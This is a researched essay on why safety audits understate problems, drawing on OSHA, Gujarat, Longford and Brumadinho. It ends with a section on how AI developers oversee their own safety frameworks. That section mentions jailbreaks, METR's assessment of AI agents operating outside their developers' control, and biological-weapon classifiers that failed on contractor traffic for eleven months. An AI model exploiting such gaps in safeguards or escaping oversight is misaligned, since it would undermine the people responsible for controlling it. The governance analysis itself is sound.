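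The CSB was still active in November 2026. *Chemical Safety Board Renews Warning on Industrial Fire Safeguards* (2026), on the blog Bureaucracy Times, reports that the board had repeated a warning about equipment for shutting off leaks remotely. The board's recommendations to EPA and OSHA on the subject had been open for more than two years.

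## Why might a company's own audit understate a problem?

Suppose a refinery's auditors find 20 relief valves overdue for testing, and testing them would mean shutting down a unit for a week. If the auditors report this, paragraph (o) requires the refinery to respond and to document the correction, and an inspector can ask for the report. If managers then postpone the tests, the report is evidence that they knew about the valves and when they found out. If the auditors write only that the testing programme "could be improved", the valves are no safer, but the report names no specific defect for the company to correct and gives an inspector much less evidence of what managers knew.

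The audit in this example could understate the problem without anyone lying. The auditors may sincerely think the milder wording is fair, especially if the refinery's managers have just spent an hour explaining why the dates are misleading.

### How a finding adds to legal risk

To support a citation, OSHA has to show that the employer knew about the condition or could have known with reasonable diligence. To prove that the violation was wilful, it must also show that the employer broke a requirement intentionally, recklessly disregarded whether it was doing so, or was plainly indifferent to employees' safety. An audit report can help prove knowledge or wilfulness. OSHA will usually have trouble calling a violation wilful if nobody noticed that a valve was overdue for testing, but the charge is much easier to make if auditors reported the valve two years ago and a manager decided not to test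 it.

The maximum penalty is $16,550 for a serious violation and $165,514 for a wilful one, according to OSHA (2026). A wilful violation also carries a minimum of $11,823. The maximums are unchanged from 2025 because the law ties the annual increase to the October consumer price index, which a government shutdown prevented statisticians from producing.

The tenfold difference between the maximum penalties for wilful and serious violations matters most when OSHA counts each instance separately, as it did after the Texas City explosion. At 2026 rates, the 301 wilful violations it alleged there would carry penalties of up to $49.8 million, but at most $5 million if they were classed as serious. Either maximum for a single violation is probably small compared with the cost of shutting down a refinery unit for a week.

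Lawsuits may worry companies more. The Australian sociologist Andrew Hopkins, in *A Corporate Dilemma*, points out that injured workers in the United States may sue for punitive damages, which can make a payout many times larger than compensation alone. Companies there fear what he calls "guilty knowledge", evidence that they knew about a hazard and didn't correct it.

### Which audits OSHA protects

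Many employers have asked OSHA to promise never to use their self-audits against them. In its *Final Policy* on voluntary self-audits (2000), the agency refused but offered narrower assurances. It explained that it sometimes needs the reports to prove what an employer knew.

Under OSHA's self-audit policy, inspectors do not routinely ask for a self-audit report at the start of an inspection or use one as a "road map" to violations. OSHA will not cite a violation that the employer found and corrected before the inspection, or before a related accident, if the employer also took steps to stop it recurring. If the employer is still correcting the violation, but is acting promptly and protecting workers in the meantime, OSHA will not treat the report as evidence of wilfulness. The employer may also get up to 25% off the penalty.

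OSHA's self-audit policy covers only voluntary audits, so an audit required by paragraph (o) of the process safety management standard gets none of the policy's assurances, whether employees or outside consultants carry it out. A furniture factory that voluntarily checks its saw guards therefore has more protection than a refinery that audits its relief valves as required.

The exclusion probably makes little difference to an employer who corrects problems quickly. OSHA described its policy on corrected violations as its existing practice, and the assurance about wilfulness as consistent with existing law. An employer working hard on a repair is not showing indifference, whatever kind of audit found the fault. The legal danger comes from findings that the company records but leaves unresolved. Auditors often know which repairs will be expensive or unwelcome, so they have the strongest reason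 to soften the findings least likely to be acted on promptly.

Some companies seek protection through attorney-client privilege, which keeps confidential communications with a lawyer out of legal proceedings. OSHA's policy did not settle how far this protection extends, and EHS Today's *Is OSHA Serious About Encouraging Voluntary Self-Audits?* noted that the draft did not address privilege. A company would struggle to claim privilege for the compliance audit, because paragraph (o) requires the employer to write a report and keep it. But a lawyer could commission a second, franker review, and the company could show the inspector the milder compliance report.

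### Delek Refining and the six-month limit

In 2008 OSHA inspected a refinery in Tyler, Texas, that Delek Refining had bought from Crown Central three years earlier. A judge later found ten unresolved items from a 2005 compliance audit and sixteen from six process hazard analyses, according to the Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission, which hears appeals of OSHA citations. The audit took place before the sale. Delek's lawyer told Legal Newsline that during the sale Delek heard that all the findings were current and "didn't really look into it".

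Delek argued that OSHA had acted too late, because the Occupational Safety and Health Act bars the agency from issuing a citation more than six months after "the occurrence of any violation". OSHA replied that leaving a finding unanswered is a continuing violation, so the six months do not begin until the employer acts. The commission agreed with OSHA by two votes to one.

The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, disagreed in *Delek Refining, Limited v. Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission* (2016) and threw out the citations over the audit and the hazard analyses. It reasoned that the standard requires a prompt response, so the violation occurs once, when the time for a prompt response runs out. Under OSHA's theory, the agency could penalise an employer for ignoring a finding from twenty years earlier, which would leave the six-month limit with almost no effect.

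The court also held that an employer doesn't have to carry out an audit's recommendation, only to decide on a response and document it. OSHA's lawyers had conceded that an employer may justifiably decline a recommendation. This argument fits hazard analyses better than compliance audits, because an engineer can reasonably reject a suggested safeguard, but a refinery can't choose to keep violating the standard. Paragraph (o) also requires employers to document "that deficiencies have been corrected", a clause the judges quoted without explaining what it adds.

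In an earlier case, OSHA argued that "promptly" means within one to two years. If the limit is one year, and auditors report a deficiency in January 2025 but nobody responds, the violation occurs in January 2026 and OSHA must issue its citation by July. An inspector who arrives at a random time in the three-year audit cycle has about a one-in-six chance of arriving during those six months.

OSHA may still be able to get around the six-month limit through the discovery rule, under which the six months start when the agency discovers the violation or should have discovered it. OSHA did not raise the rule in the Delek case, and the judges said their decision cast no doubt on it. If courts accept the rule for audit findings, employers will lose much of the protection Delek won, because OSHA usually learns of a finding only when an inspector reads the report.

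The ruling weakens the incentive to respond to findings, though the penalty was already small. The court estimated that an audit takes eight to ten skilled employees up to a week, so the $6,300 penalty for each citation was probably less than the cost of the audit. For the same reason, the ruling makes it slightly safer to write findings down. But it may discourage auditors from recording the same deficiency in the next audit, because the employer would presumably have to respond promptly again, and a new six-month period would follow.

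The ruling does not excuse the faults themselves. In the same case, the court upheld a $6,300 citation against Delek for not inspecting the equipment that keeps hazardous vapour out of a control room. An old audit report can also still be evidence that an employer knew about a fault. EPA has more time to act than OSHA. Its almost identical audit clause was made under the Clean Air Act, and violations of that act fall under a five-year limit, as the Louisiana Law Blog explains.

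### Pressure from colleagues and managers

Fear of liability changes the language of audits. According to Hopkins, lawyers advise companies to avoid describing anything as an organisational failure, and auditors are often told to call a deficiency a "challenge" or an "improvement opportunity". He doubts that this reduces liability, but thinks it makes the problem look less urgent to readers. Softer wording can also turn a finding into an observation, which requires no response.

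Hopkins quotes a 1997 study of the American chemical industry, which found that companies often discouraged technical staff from writing reports about unsafe items until managers had decided whether to fix them or prepare a credible explanation for leaving them. A deficiency handled this way may never appear in an audit report.

Auditors also have to get along with the people they audit. In *The process safety audit*, Lee Allford describes a survey of European Process Safety Centre members, all large multinationals. More than half staffed their audits entirely with employees from the company's other sites. Allford warns that these auditors may identify too closely with the site they are auditing. They may also hold back for personal reasons, since an engineer who writes a harsh report on another refinery may find that refinery's staff auditing her own unit a year later.

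Financial incentives can also lead an audit to understate problems. Some companies reduce an audit to a single score and tie individual and site rewards to it. A manager whose bonus depends on the score can gain as much by talking an auditor out of a finding as by correcting the problem, which costs more. If the bonus depends on production or injury rates instead, the manager gains nothing from a thorough audit and may lose production time while staff deal with the results.

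Allford reports that managers who take over a site increasingly ask for an early audit, perhaps to set a baseline for their own performance. A new manager can blame any deficiencies it finds on a predecessor and take credit when the next audit goes better. The same auditors could therefore meet much less resistance in a manager's first month than in the fifth year.

### Good news at Longford

Hopkins developed many of these ideas from an explosion at Esso's gas plant in Longford, Australia, that killed two workers and injured eight on September 25, 1998. According to the coroner's findings, *Inquest into the deaths of Peter Brubeck Wilson and John Francis Lowery*, pumps that circulated warm oil stopped that morning, and a heat exchanger that normally ran at about 100°C cooled to as low as −48°C. The cold made its steel brittle. When workers restarted the pumps, warm oil flowed into the exchanger,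 which cracked and released a cloud of flammable vapour.

Esso's procedures called for a hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, of every major existing plant. In a HAZOP, a team goes through a process part by part and asks what would happen if, for example, the flow stopped or the temperature fell. Esso did this for the two newer gas plants at Longford. Every year from 1995 to 1998, it budgeted for a study of the oldest plant, where the accident happened, but never carried it out. A Royal Commission found no satisfactory explanation for this, and thought it "inconceivable" that a HAZOP would have failed to reveal factors behind the accident.

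An external team that assessed Esso's safety management system in March and April 1998 reported that the company had applied it successfully, even though a study was three years late. An auditor could have noticed that delay without understanding brittle steel. The Royal Commission concluded that the team's method must have been flawed.

Hopkins, who gave expert evidence to the commission, put more blame on how bad news got lost inside the company. According to Gale's *VIC: Esso failed to learn from previous disasters* (1999), a news agency report, he told reporters that the general manager had summarised a major safety audit as basically "everything's OK at Longford". People dislike passing on bad news, he said, so it disappears as each level of management summarises what it hears from below. Esso's spokesman replied that Hopkins was relying on transcripts of other witnesses and understood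 little about how the plant worked.

If managers' summaries leave out the bad news, executives can ask for the full reports, but that won't help if the auditors never recorded the problem. The commission's criticism suggests that the problem was already missing from the 1998 assessment before anyone summarised it.

The auditors also depended on what workers reported. On August 28, four weeks before the explosion, the flow of warm oil had stopped in a similar way without causing damage. Nobody filed an incident report, because staff rarely did so unless a process upset had injured someone or damaged property. *Safety and accident analysis* (2019), a review of Hopkins's book on the accident, notes that he listed inadequate auditing and a preoccupation with lost-time injuries among its organisational causes.

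After the explosion, Esso had its lawyers formally conduct the company's investigation so that it could claim legal privilege. The state of Victoria had passed a law to override such claims. Esso challenged the law and lost, but the delay kept the details of its investigation from the Royal Commission. A coroner did obtain a draft report by investigators from Esso's parent company, Exxon, which listed the missing HAZOP as a contributing factor. Their final report did not mention it, and nobody gave evidence to explain the change. Although this was an accident investigation, an audit finding can be left out of a final report in the same way.

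Hopkins argues that secrecy did not help Esso. A court fined the company A$2 million, then a record for a workplace safety case in Australia, although prosecutors presented no evidence that Esso had known of the hazard. The offence was essentially its failure to look for the hazard. Hopkins estimates compensation to workers and their families at about A$4.2 million. The company also lost A$200 million in sales, spent A$100 million restoring the gas supply and had to begin a A$350 million programme to reduce risks at the site. On these figures, the fine and compensation came to about 1% of the other costs.

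The comparison is a good argument for finding faults early, but it has two weaknesses. Hopkins limits his legal argument to Australia, which has no real equivalent of the American wilful violation. Also, the losses from an accident are only possible, whereas an audit finding creates work and legal exposure immediately, so a manager who expects to change jobs in two years may prefer to risk an accident.

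### The case for insiders

Internal auditors have some advantages over outside auditors. Allford notes that they are likely to know where to look for trouble and that they take good practice back to their own sites. BP's own employees discovered that the Cherry Point refinery had closed fire water findings without doing the tests.

Workers may also speak more freely to someone from their own company than to an inspector who can issue a citation, but this depends partly on what managers do with the information. Hopkins studied safety attitudes at a BHP Billiton plant in Western Australia shortly before a major accident there, and the company did not share his findings with the workforce. Some employees were then reluctant to help a government inquiry, which they expected to be a similar "waste of time". At Esso, a review after the explosion found that some staff held back information because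 they didn't trust senior managers. An auditor from another Esso site would probably have met the same reluctance.

Legal protection might encourage franker reports. In a related programme, OSHA's *Consultation Agreements* (2000) already makes information from government-funded safety consultation visits confidential, while requiring employers to tell employees the results. A similar rule for compliance audits would let auditors write more bluntly and still allow workers to check whether the company had made the repairs.

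The main objection to complete confidentiality is that it would also protect an employer who read about a dangerous fault and ignored it for years. OSHA could avoid this by extending its policy on voluntary audits to mandatory ones, since that policy protects only employers who act promptly. But this would do less than complete confidentiality to encourage candor from auditors who expect their managers to delay.

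Research on environmental rules gives some idea of when self-policing works. The EPA reduces penalties for companies that find, disclose and correct their own violations. In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), Jodi Short and Michael Toffel used data from 1993 to 2003 to examine whether American industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act followed through on commitments to police themselves. Facilities were more likely to follow through if regulators watched them closely and if they had committed without an explicit threat of penalties, and less likely if they had poor compliance records.

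In *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (2011), Toffel and Short found that companies that voluntarily disclosed violations later improved their compliance and environmental performance. Regulators also shifted enforcement away from these companies, and the improvement suggests this trust was largely justified.

These companies chose to come forward, but the PSM standard requires the plants it covers to audit themselves, so the average result for volunteers may be too optimistic a guide to compliance audits. The finding about close supervision is also discouraging for the PSM standard, because OSHA can fully inspect few plants.

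## Do independent auditors find more?

An auditor can be independent of a plant in who employs her, who chooses her, and who pays her. A consultant hired by a refinery to audit it has a different employer, but the refinery still chooses and pays her. If she reports 20 overdue relief valves and the managers dislike the report, they can hire someone else for the next audit.

Using outside auditors does not guarantee a good audit. Outside auditors accepted the gas detectors at La Porte, and an external team praised Esso's safety system months before the Longford explosion. The Baker Panel's consultants found more than BP's auditors, but they also had more time and wider criteria. A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat provides better evidence on how the way auditors are chosen and paid affects their work.

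### The Gujarat experiment

From 1996, Gujarat required factories with high pollution potential to hire an outside auditor every year. The auditors visited three times, measured pollutants in the factory's waste water and chimney gas, and reported to both the factory and the state regulator. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could decertify any that cheated. No firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row.

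Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different way of choosing and paying factories' auditors. Under the existing system, factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit. A proper audit at a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000, which suggests that auditors often skipped some of the measurements.

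The experiment covered 473 factories, mostly textile plants, around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly put about half of them into a new system for 2009 and 2010, while the rest kept choosing and paying their own auditors. In the new system, the researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees (about $900) from a central pool.

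Staff from engineering colleges also rechecked a random 20% of the auditors' readings in the new system. They arrived unannounced, typically ten days after the auditor, and measured the same pollutants at the same places. In the second year, the auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the rechecks. The more accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

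Near the end of the second year, the colleges also rechecked some factories in the old system without telling the auditors. For particles in chimney gas, auditors there had reported 93% of factories as within the legal limit, including 73% with readings between 75% and 100% of the limit. The rechecks found 19% in that range and 59% over the limit. Across all pollutants, auditors reported compliance about 29 percentage points more often than the rechecks found it.

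In the new system, this gap shrank by about 80%, to roughly five percentage points. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at a factory in the new system than at one in the old system. A shift toward more honest firms therefore can't explain the improvement.

Some of the readings that seem false may have been accurate when taken, because factories knew when the auditor was coming and could run cleaner that day, whereas the rechecks were a surprise. But this doesn't explain why so many readings fell just below the limit, or why the gap between audits and rechecks was much smaller in the new system, where factories also knew the date of the audit.

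About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at factories in both groups. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at factories in the new system, a modest reduction compared with the spread between factories. Most of the drop was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The share of readings within legal limits barely rose, because the dirtiest factories made most of the cuts and many of them still exceeded the limits afterwards.

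The regulator's behaviour probably explains this pattern, because a factory slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest report. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of its actions against factories polluting at over ten times the limit, but in less than 10% of its actions against factories just above the limit.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they can't say how much each one contributed. They argue that the parts depend on each other. Without rechecks, an auditor could take the higher fee and still invent the readings, and if factories kept choosing their auditors, a reputation for leniency would still bring in business. Reported pollution in the new system jumped when pay for accuracy began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but they did not randomise that change. They followed the factories for only two years,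 and they warn that the people doing the rechecks might eventually collude with auditors.

### What carries over to process safety

The experiment compared outside auditors with other outside auditors, so it does not show whether a refinery should stop using its own employees as auditors. It does show that most of the problem can remain when the audited company chooses and pays the auditors, even if they work for a separate employer, have professional qualifications and could lose their licence. A consultant who audits a chemical plant has the same incentives.

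Rechecking is harder in process safety audits than in emissions testing, where two people can measure the same chimney ten days apart and compare numbers. A second safety auditor can repeat some factual checks, such as whether a relief valve has a test certificate or a vessel's inspection is overdue. But no instrument measures whether management of change works, and two competent auditors may disagree about whether three late safety reviews amount to a finding or an observation.

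Paying auditors for accuracy could make an audit worse. If an auditor's bonus depended on agreeing with a second auditor, she would have a reason to concentrate on dates and certificates and leave out uncertain judgements, such as whether a tower could overflow. A company or regulator could avoid some of this by rechecking only the facts and paying a flat fee for the judgements.

Random assignment also takes more work at a refinery than at a small textile plant, because each new auditor has to learn a complicated process. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for more than a year where learning about the client takes a lot of work. A refinery could keep the same assigned auditor for two successive audits, for example, although she might grow too friendly with its staff.

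Gujarat's regulator also received every audit report, and in the year before the experiment it had cut off utilities to about 10% of the factories at least once. OSHA sees a compliance audit only if it asks for one. A more honest report on a refinery might therefore reach only the managers who had already postponed the repairs.

### Brumadinho

On January 25, 2019, a dam holding back waste from the mining company Vale burst at Brumadinho, Brazil, and killed 270 people. Four months earlier, the German certification company TÜV SÜD had confirmed that the dam was safe, according to *TÜV SÜD criminal investigation in Germany re role in Brumadinho dam collapse*, a page by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, which tracks companies' human rights records.

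In March 2018 TÜV SÜD's Brazilian subsidiary reported problems with the dam's drainage, but its recommendations were largely ignored. During an inspection, its staff also noticed that the dam fell short of the required safety factor, the ratio of a dam's strength to the forces acting on it. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, they used a new and faulty calculation method instead of refusing to certify the dam.

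A blog post on the same site, the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *O rompimento da barragem de Brumadinho foi causada por uma normalização*, gives a slightly different account, in which TÜV SÜD lowered the minimum safety factor until the dam passed. An investigating committee found that the scientific article cited to support this was not meant to set minimum safety factors. In both accounts, the auditors changed the test after finding the deficiency.

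TÜV SÜD was an outside auditor, but Vale chose and paid it. Around the time of the audit, TÜV SÜD accepted a considerably larger consultancy contract from Vale. *When commodity traders get caught*, an article by the Swiss campaign group Public Eye, attributes the certificate to the inspectors' fear of losing their client. Brazilian prosecutors suspected that Vale officials had persuaded the auditors to "correct" their first assessment.

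TÜV SÜD denies legal liability. In a statement, TÜV SÜD (2019) said its declaration of stability described the dam's condition when the declaration was sent to Vale. This would be a reasonable defence if the dam had deteriorated later, but it does not answer the allegation that the dam had already failed the original test. Prosecutors in Munich said in May 2026 that they expected to finish their investigation by the end of the year or in early 2027.

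### EPA's changing rules on outside audits

In 2017 EPA adopted a rule requiring plants to have a third-party audit after an accident serious enough to report to the agency, such as one that killed or injured people. Plants would have had to comply by 2021 or 2022. In December 2019, under President Trump, EPA withdrew the requirement because the agency no longer considered it "reasonable or practicable" (quoted by Beveridge & Diamond).

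Under President Biden, EPA initially proposed requiring outside audits mainly for plants with two accidents in five years. The final rule, *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2024), again set the threshold at one accident. It also allowed regulators to order an audit at a plant where conditions could lead to a release. According to Beveridge & Diamond, plants have until May 10, 2027, to comply.

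After Trump returned to office, EPA announced in March 2025 that it would reconsider the rule. EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026), published that February, proposed either abolishing the requirement or limiting it to plants with two reportable accidents in five years. Under the second option, the requirement would begin three years after the final rule and expire ten years later unless renewed, and EPA would collect data on whether the audits worked.

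On August 7, 2026, the law firm Spencer Fane still expected EPA to issue a final rule later that year (*EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations*). The 2027 deadline applies unless EPA changes it.

Even the 2024 rule would give auditors only limited independence. The lead auditor must come from outside the company, but other team members can be company employees, including staff from a sister plant. The company still hires the auditor. The table compares this with the other arrangements.

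| Audit | Works for a different employer | Chosen by someone else | Paid by someone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| BP's audits before 2005 | No | No | No |
| TÜV SÜD at Brumadinho | Yes | No | No |
| Gujarat, old system | Yes | No | No |
| Gujarat, new system | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| EPA's 2024 rule | Lead auditor only | No | No |

The rule does limit one temptation by barring anyone who works on an audit for a third-party auditor from taking a job with the company for two years afterwards. EPA now proposes to drop this ban, arguing that it could discourage experts from accepting the work, since a large company may own many plants, and that no data show it would reduce accidents. But the Brumadinho case suggests that the prospect of future work from a client can be a serious problem.

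### Industry's objections

Industry groups challenged the 2024 rule in court. The National Association of Chemical Distributors' *Petition for Review* (2024) also lists the American Petroleum Institute and the American Chemistry Council as challengers. The petition concerns the whole rule, so it doesn't show how strongly each group opposes outside audits. The American Chemistry Council requires such audits of its own members. According to the law firm Sidley's *Environmental, Health, and Safety Update* (2026), most lawsuits over this series of rules are pending but dormant.

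One objection to outside audits is their cost. EPA now accepts that plants have limited resources for process safety, and that managing outside auditors could take staff away from other safety work. It adds that a poor audit could produce useless or even harmful recommendations. But a plant must already pay for a compliance audit every three years, so the extra cost is only the difference between an outside audit and an internal one.

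EPA also questions whether one accident is a good reason to require an outside audit. Of 801 plants that had a reportable accident between 2004 and 2013, 522 (65%) had no other accident within ten years. But 35% had another, a rate high enough to justify a closer look at many of these plants.

Companies also doubt that there are enough qualified auditors. In 2016 a panel reviewing how OSHA's plans would affect small businesses recommended more study of whether outside auditors would be available and know enough about the processes. EPA replied in 2024 that its flexible rules on audit teams would help, but it now acknowledges that it has no data on the number of auditors.

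Demand for outside auditors would probably be modest. Plants had 81 reportable accidents in 2023, according to EPA figures cited in Holland & Knight's *EPA's Proposed Rule Signals Rollback Of Chemical Safety Requirements*. Even if each accident led to a separate outside audit, there would be 81 nationwide. The narrower proposal would require far fewer, since only 57 plants had more than one accident between 2019 and 2023. A small plant with an unusual process might still struggle to find an auditor who understands it.

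Outside auditors also pose a confidentiality problem, because they learn a plant's trade secrets and may later work for a competitor. A confidentiality agreement protects those secrets reasonably well, but it does not remove the legal risk created by a written finding. That risk would grow if EPA collected the reports, as it is considering under its second option.

EPA mainly argues that it lacks evidence. It says third-party audits clearly helped where it required them in settlements with individual companies, but that it can't tell from those cases which other plants would benefit. It also found no figures showing that replacing self-audits with outside audits improves compliance. This describes the evidence fairly, but EPA withdrew its first requirement before any plant had to comply, so that rule could not have produced any data. The ten-year trial would be more informative if EPA also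 assigned and paid some of the auditors, as the researchers did in Gujarat.

### Strengthening an audit that stays inside the company

A company can keep its own auditors and still have an outsider check whether it has corrected their findings. This would not help with problems the auditors missed, but it would directly address findings that were closed too early. Anyone who asked for the test records would have discovered that the fire water findings at Cherry Point and the ventilation finding at La Porte had been closed too early.

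These cases show that such a check could have worked, but not how much it would improve safety across many plants. It would be fairly cheap because the checker only needs to verify particular repairs. The checker would also have to ask whether the company had corrected the cause of each problem.

Workers can help auditors learn what people actually do. The 2024 rule requires plants to let employees report unaddressed hazards, anonymously if they wish, according to EPA's summary. Employees can report to their employer or to EPA, and plants must keep records of the reports for three years. According to Holland & Knight, the 2026 proposal would scale back other forms of participation, including employees' authority to stop unsafe work, but would keep a written participation plan and an annual notice to employees.

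The evidence for worker participation comes mostly from accidents. Operators at La Porte knew about the draining inside the building, and workers at Texas City feared a catastrophe. But operators can also get used to a hazard, as they did with the rupture disks at Whiting. Workers are therefore a good source on daily practice, but auditors also need someone with the technical knowledge to recognise its dangers.

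The 2024 rule also requires companies to send the results of third-party audits to people above the plant's managers. After an audit, a company must decide how to respond to each finding within 90 days and send the responses and a schedule to the board's audit committee or an equivalent. A senior officer must also sign the response report, with a warning about fines and imprisonment for false statements. EPA still supports the deadline and the signature but proposes to drop the requirement to report to the board, because no data show that it would improve compliance.

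BP's history gives some support for reports to the board. Its directors would at least have learned about the recurring backlogs from a list of late inspections, although they might not have acted on it. The list would need to include specific equipment and dates, because managers can leave bad news out of their summaries.

The evidence for sending reports to the regulator is stronger but mixed. In Gujarat, factories cut pollution when the regulator began to receive more accurate reports. But auditors in the old system also sent their reports to the regulator, and they often falsified them. If OSHA collected every compliance audit without checking any, companies would have more reason to soften their findings.

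Random re-audits could reduce that temptation. Suppose a company's auditor checks 30 relief valves and records five overdue ones as up to date. If a second auditor rechecks six of the 30 at random, the same 20% as in Gujarat, the chance of catching at least one of the five is about 70%. If the first auditor misreported only one valve, the chance of catching it is 20%.

The Gujarat experiment is the best evidence for re-audits, but the researchers combined them with random assignment of auditors and higher pay. They also found tentative signs that auditors in the old system reported more accurately after someone recently rechecked one of their clients. A company that re-audits its own plants would still choose and pay both auditors, so the effect might be weaker.

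Rechecking the same 30 valves also shows only whether the first auditor reported them correctly. To find out whether the first auditor missed a problem elsewhere, the second would have to walk through the unit and pick some valves that the first had not checked.

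## How do AI developers check that they follow their own safety frameworks?

A safety framework is an AI developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and which safeguards it will then apply. For example, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tests whether a model could significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make a chemical or biological weapon. If a model could, Anthropic plans to run classifiers, which are programs that detect and block dangerous conversations, and to pay outsiders who find ways around the classifiers.

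Some parts of such a policy are easy to check. A company's records should show whether it ran its tests on time and whether the classifiers were switched on. It is much harder to decide whether a model has reached a threshold or whether a safeguard is good enough, because the tests are uncertain and the thresholds contain vague words like "significantly". The developer writes the thresholds, runs most of the tests and usually decides what the results mean.

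### Who decides at Anthropic

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose current version took effect in July, employees write a Risk Report every three to six months and collect criticism of it from colleagues. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether to train or release models. They send the report, the criticism and their decision to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that appoints some of the directors.

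The board and the trust therefore normally learn of a decision after it is made. They have to approve a report only if Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the risk from other companies' models.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer interprets the policy, approves models under it, and receives reports from staff who think the company has broken it. To limit this power, Anthropic lets staff report anonymously and go to an executive who doesn't work for the officer. At least one board member can receive complaints about the officer. At least 200 employees also see each Risk Report without redactions, so many people could notice a false statement.

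Anthropic commits to commissioning a third-party review about once a year, which is the closest thing to a compliance audit. The reviewer assesses whether the company followed its main procedures, "not substantive outcomes", so a reviewer could confirm that the chief executive approved a report and the board received it without asking whether the risk was low. Anthropic also promises regular internal reviews, but its policy does not require it to publish the results of either type of review.

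Outside experts may also examine the reasoning in a Risk Report. Anthropic has to arrange this only if the report both covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses the policy's threshold for automating AI research, and leaves out so much that outsiders can't judge its conclusions. GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, calls "highly capable" a very high bar in its analysis *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The trust can ask for an outside review of any report. It had not done so for the August 2026 report, according to thezvi's blog post *Anthropic Risk Report*.

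Anthropic also grades its own progress on safety goals. In February 2026 it set a goal of building an internal method for finding jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past a model's safeguards. The method had to do at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty programme combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* lists the goal as completed in October, after a comparison with bounties that ran from April to September. Anthropic chose the goal, built the system and judged the result, but it had published the standard it had to meet more than seven months earlier, which makes a lenient grade easier to spot.

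### OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) compares nine developers. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, organised the October 2025 Superintelligence Statement, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence. One of the index's 37 indicators is whether a company endorsed that statement. The institute collected evidence up to June 3, 2026, but seven outside experts assigned the grades, and the institute averaged them. Some of these experts also campaign for stricter control of AI.

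Anthropic received the highest overall grade, a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C, Meta a D+ and xAI an F. The table gives the five companies' grades in the two areas closest to compliance and a relevant recommendation for each.

| Company | Safety framework | Governance | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B- | B | Replace qualitative thresholds with numerical ones |
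| OpenAI | C+ | C | Stop leaders from overriding the Safety Advisory Group |
| Google DeepMind | C | C- | Make clear who decides, and set up an independent audit |
| Meta | C- | D+ | Set up audits of the framework |
| xAI | D | F | Tie thresholds to release decisions and binding safeguards |

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal body, reviews test results and safeguards. If the company's leaders can overrule it, the final decision belongs to people who are also responsible for the company's commercial success. The institute could not tell which body, if any, could stop a release at Google DeepMind without top executives' agreement.

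The grades partly measure how much a company discloses. The institute sent each company a survey to fill gaps in the public record, and xAI did not answer, so its grade depends on published material. A company could score badly despite having good controls that it hasn't disclosed, but outsiders have no reason to assume that controls exist if a company won't describe them.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let outsiders examine some of their internal practices. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, assessed the risk that AI agents working inside these companies could begin operating outside their control. The pilot assessed risk rather than compliance, so a company could have done well in it and still have broken a commitment in its safety framework.

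### What twelve frameworks say about audits

In December 2025, researchers at SaferAI published a more detailed study of the frameworks themselves. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed the twelve companies that had published a framework after an international AI summit in Seoul in 2024.

They scored each framework against 65 criteria, grouped under identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process. For each of the 780 scores, they quoted the framework, gave their reasons and suggested an improvement. They then weighted the criteria to give each framework an overall percentage. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%.

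Seven of the twelve companies scored 0% on involving internal auditors. The median score for having an executive risk officer was also 0%. Only Anthropic, which scored 75%, described such a position in detail.

These scores rate documents, so a company that scored zero may have internal auditors whom its framework doesn't mention, and one with a high score may not follow its framework. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that scoring involves judgement. Their standard came from a risk management framework that one of them, Siméon Campos, had helped to write, based on practices in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Another group might have chosen different criteria or weights. Several companies have since revised their policies. Anthropic completely rewrote its policy in February 2026, so its 34% score doesn't apply to the current version.

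But the standard was not impossibly strict. A company that matched the best of the twelve frameworks on each criterion would have scored 54% overall and 75% on governance, where the median was 20%.

The study also found that many of the frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development. If a company promises to pause "as appropriate" and doesn't, an auditor can report that it continued development but can hardly call this a breach.

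### Eleven months without filters

Anthropic disclosed a serious failure in its August 2026 Risk Report. It had first released models with classifiers against biological weapons in May 2025. From then until April 2026, the classifiers did not work on any traffic from the platforms where contractors give feedback on Claude's answers, according to Constantin's *Anthropic Risk Report* (The Next Web, 2026). About 50,000 people had access to these platforms, and they generated around 133 million exchanges.

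A setting meant only for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the logging, and without the logging nobody received a list of suspicious conversations to review. Anthropic allows trusted users some exemptions from its classifiers, but outside vendors, rather than Anthropic, had vetted these contractors. Anthropic acknowledged that many of those vendors could not have screened out even a fairly unsophisticated attacker.

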